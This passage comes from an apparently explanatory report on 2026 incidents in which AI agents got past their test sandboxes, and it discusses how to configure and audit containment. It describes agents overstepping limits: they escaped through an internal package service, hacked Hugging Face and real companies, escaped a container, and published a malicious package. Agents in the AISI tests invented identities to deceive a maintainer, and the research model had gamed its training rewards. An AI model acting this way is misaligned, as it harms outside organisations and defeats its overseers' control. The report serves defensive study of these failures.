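| Google | None | A configuration error opened a connection | Misconfigured |
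| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Open access | The testers had allowed it | Absent by choice |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws. The agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service, got online and went looking for the answers to their test. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. They gained administrator access to one group of servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

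An internal research model did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and is available to customers.

OpenAI had put a boundary between the agents and the internet, and the agents breached it. But other controls were weak or missing. Many test runs shared one credential for the package service, and the service could reach the whole internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the general lesson that if an agent takes over an allowlisted service, it can reach whatever that service can reach. GitLab recommends treating every internal service that an untrusted program can contact as if it were exposed to the internet, and limiting what that service can contact.

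OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission and exchanging messages with other agents.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
- On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

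Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act as well as a failure to notice. OpenAI did not link the attack to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. OpenAI has since added monitoring of its models' reasoning, which it believes would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

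Containers also gave limited protection. On 19 July, agents escaped from one through a recently published kernel flaw, which supports the usual advice to run high-risk code on its own kernel and install updates quickly.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards for finding answers in unintended ways. The test then gave it problems it perhaps couldn't solve. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. An agent with a solvable task has less reason to test its boundaries, so an accounts agent that can report a missing account number and move on is safer than one that has to clear every invoice.

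The application layer may also have mattered a great deal. The test ran without the instructions and filters that OpenAI's customers get. When OpenAI repeated it with the instructions and harness from Codex, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task could drop to less than 1% of its earlier level. Codex's Auto-review would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These experiments are preliminary and come from the company whose models were at fault. But they are some of the only evidence from a serious incident about what a prompt would have prevented, and they suggest it would have prevented most of the attempts. They don't show that a prompt could replace the boundary, since even small failure rates add up over thousands of runs.

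### Networks that people left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed passwords and a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that stayed public for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers.

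Claude could reach the internet without breaking out of the test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, had left the connection open. Nobody had checked every network path before the tests began or watched the runs live. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusion either.

The prompt made things worse by wrongly telling Claude that it had no internet access, so Claude mistook real companies for fictional parts of the exercise. Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed the permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That supports writing good instructions, but a closed network would have kept Claude offline even with the faulty prompt.

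The three models involved behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then decided that it wasn't. The newest, an internal test model, stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three cases. But in September, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A company therefore can't assume that its next model will be less likely to use a connection that somebody left open.

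In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, who runs the monitoring company Coralogix, describes a similar case at Google. A configuration error gave a Gemini agent internet access, and it entered three real systems before it eventually detected the mistake and stopped. The missing controls he lists are all standard: network isolation, a list of permitted targets, credentials with limited rights and a separate check before each action. Assaraf sells products in this field and his account is brief, so it can't establish how the error happened or whether any of these controls were partly in place.

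AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July 2026, with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that its agents could download tools. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a person being alert.

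Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These aren't reliable rates for the two models, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind, and some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had assumed that a trained model wouldn't need that instruction.

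The sandbox kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and the agents never tried to break out. But it wasn't meant to protect anyone on the internet. AISI already limited network access in its other tests, and now requires staff to justify opening it.

### Ordinary configuration faults

Most companies don't run hacking tests, but they can make the same mistakes with an ordinary coding agent. GitLab, for example, documents the gaps in its own sandbox. By default, the agent runs unprotected if the sandbox can't start, which can happen because a package is missing or the host doesn't grant the privileges the sandbox needs.

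The administrator's network rules depend on the sandbox, so they stop applying when it does. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, the agent can then reach any address that its host machine can. GitLab recommends adding a firewall on the host. The firewall would still work, because it doesn't depend on the sandbox.

GitLab chose this default to keep work running, which matters to customers. In June 2026, for example, a change to the default settings stopped agents from starting in new projects whenever the sandbox was on, according to GitLab's *2026-06-03* (2026). An administrator under pressure to get agents working again might well have turned the sandbox off. A company that wants to keep a strict setting in place needs a sandbox that rarely fails and a quick way to repair it.

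A sandbox may also cover less than an administrator assumes. GitLab's *Configure flow execution* warns that a project's set-up script runs outside the sandbox and can use the user's access token. Anyone who can edit the script can therefore run code with another user's rights. According to GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems*, the sandbox in June 2026 covered only agents that ran as jobs on GitLab's runners, not those in a code editor or in GitLab's chat. GitLab has since documented a separate sandbox for agents on a user's own computer.

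Three other faults recur in these incidents and documents. One is an overly broad allowlist. GitLab offers a recommended list of more than 100 addresses, including public code-sharing and file-storage services where anyone can open an account. GitLab leaves the list off by default and warns that an agent could use these addresses to send data out. An administrator who turns the list on to fix one failed download also gives the agent access to every other address on it.

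Another fault is a token with too many rights. PocketOS's key, Kiro's operator permissions and OpenAI's shared credential all gave agents more access than the task needed. Teams often start with a powerful token because it makes the first version work, and nothing forces them to replace it later. The excess rights don't affect how well the agent works, so teams don't notice the fault until something goes wrong.

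The third is an enforcement process that the agent can stop or reconfigure. If a monitor runs under the same account as the agent, the operating system lets the agent control it like any other program under that account. Settings files can have the same weakness. GitLab's developers found that their sandbox kept its settings in a folder that the agent also needed to write to. *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* proposes moving the settings somewhere the agent can't write, and GitLab's published configuration now blocks writes to the old folder.

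### How far to trust the incidents as evidence

Only one of the cases involved a breach, but that doesn't show that boundaries nearly always hold when people set them up properly. When a database blocks an agent's command and the agent tries something else, usually nobody reports it. Deletions and break-ins get attention because they went badly, and cases in which a chatbot apologised get more attention than most.

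Some incidents also go unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, and it found them in July only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Organisations are least likely to find breaches that leave no obvious damage, so breaches may be underrepresented compared with deletions, which the owner discovers the same day.

The reports rarely include the number of uneventful runs. Anthropic's is an exception, with six harmful runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That rate doesn't measure how often sandboxes fail, because none of the six runs had a working network barrier in place. Nobody has published how many coding agents worked with a production password this year without deleting anything.

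Prompt rules are especially likely to look less effective than they are. A database can leave a record when it blocks a deletion, but there is nothing to record when an instruction keeps the agent from considering the deletion at all. Lemkin's 11 warnings are famous because they failed, and there is no way to count the agents that obeyed the first warning. OpenAI's repeat of its test helps address this problem because it compares the same kind of task with and without the production instructions.

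The laboratory cases are also unusual because the testers had removed safeguards and asked the agents to hack something. AISI has found no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. An accounts agent with a few tools and a solvable job hasn't been told to look for flaws in a package service and has little opportunity to do so. It is much more likely to fail as Kiro did, by making a bad decision with too many permissions.

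### Did the boundaries fail, or were proper ones missing?

These events can be read as evidence that boundaries fail too. OpenAI employs skilled security engineers and had built an environment meant to contain hacking agents, yet its agents found flaws that nobody knew about. This seems to support Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to analyse completely. The package service was part of the boundary, even if nobody thought of it that way, and nobody could have analysed it completely. On this reading, a company should expect any single boundary to fail against a strong enough agent, and should therefore care how the model behaves once that happens. OpenAI now says that no single control should count as fully robust. It has added a second, independent layer of network isolation and more training against such behaviour.

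The other reading is that proper boundaries were missing. The chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues in TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* that a properly configured sandbox would have changed the outcome at Hugging Face. The deletions, the open connections at Anthropic and Google, and the shared credential and unrestricted package service at OpenAI all support his view.

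His argument is hard to test, though, because after any breach somebody can find a control that would have prevented it and call the sandbox improper for lacking it. If "proper" just means "not yet broken", the claim can't be disproved and doesn't help a company choose a sandbox. It becomes testable only if people agree on what counts as proper before the incident.

The evidence so far favours the second reading for everyday agents, whose failures mostly involved unnecessary access. It favours the first reading for agents that can find new software flaws, because fixing every known fault in OpenAI's set-up could still have left unknown ones. The two readings have more in common than their supporters suggest, since both lead to narrower access and more than one layer of control. They differ on whether a company that has taken these steps still needs to worry about the model.

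### Ways to verify a sandbox

A start-up check is the easiest test to run. Before the agent begins, a program in the same sandbox tries several things that should fail, such as contacting an outside address, writing beyond the workspace and reading a password file. If any attempt succeeds, the agent doesn't start. This check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. It wouldn't have found the flaws at OpenAI, because it tests only what its author thought of. The company has to supply the check from outside the project, so nobody working on the project can weaken it.

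The check needs repeating because a later change can reopen a closed path. OpenAI says gaps often arise from several unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is developing tools that use its own models to keep attacking its research environments. Assaraf's team tests its controls by trying to reach the same forbidden result through different routes. It counts a test as passed only if the action had no outside effect and the block left a complete record.

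Independent audits could supply the standard that the Coder executive's argument needs. He favours the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a public project that scores seven parts of a sandbox, including its network, files and credentials. Each part gets a strength from 0 to 4:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The agent's program can ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces it, but an operator could change it |
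| 3 | The kernel enforces it, and nobody can lift it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

He gave OpenAI's network boundary a 2 and found too little public information at the time to score several other parts. The project has scored 26 products, almost entirely from their documentation. It also includes a program for testing a real sandbox, whose results would be much stronger evidence. He also points out that the scores leave out what happens after containment fails, such as how quickly an alert reaches a person and who can shut the agent down. This omission matters because AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert, while OpenAI's agents were online for more than a week before the company stopped them.

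An auditor also needs freedom to choose what to examine. OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fell outside that period, so the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

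Vendors could supply the missing denominators by publishing denial rates. A vendor could report how many runs its sandbox covered, how many forbidden attempts it blocked, how many it later found had got through, and how many runs started without protection. A low number of denials could mean that the agent behaved well or that the log is broken. Planting forbidden attempts and counting how many the log records would distinguish the two. Running the same tasks with and without a prompt rule, behind the same boundary, would show how many attempts the rule prevents.

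Such figures could show which reading is right. If agents kept breaking out of sandboxes that had scored well in an independent audit, boundaries would be weaker than their supporters think. If nearly all the failures came from sandboxes that had scored badly or hadn't started, the problem would be installation and upkeep.

The accounts department can test its own controls without waiting for them. Each morning, before the agent opens its first invoice, a script could use the agent's login to try to change a dummy supplier's record, contact an outside website, and request a one-cent payment to an account that isn't on the register. All three attempts should fail and appear in the log. If one succeeds, or if the log is empty, the agent stays off until somebody finds out why.
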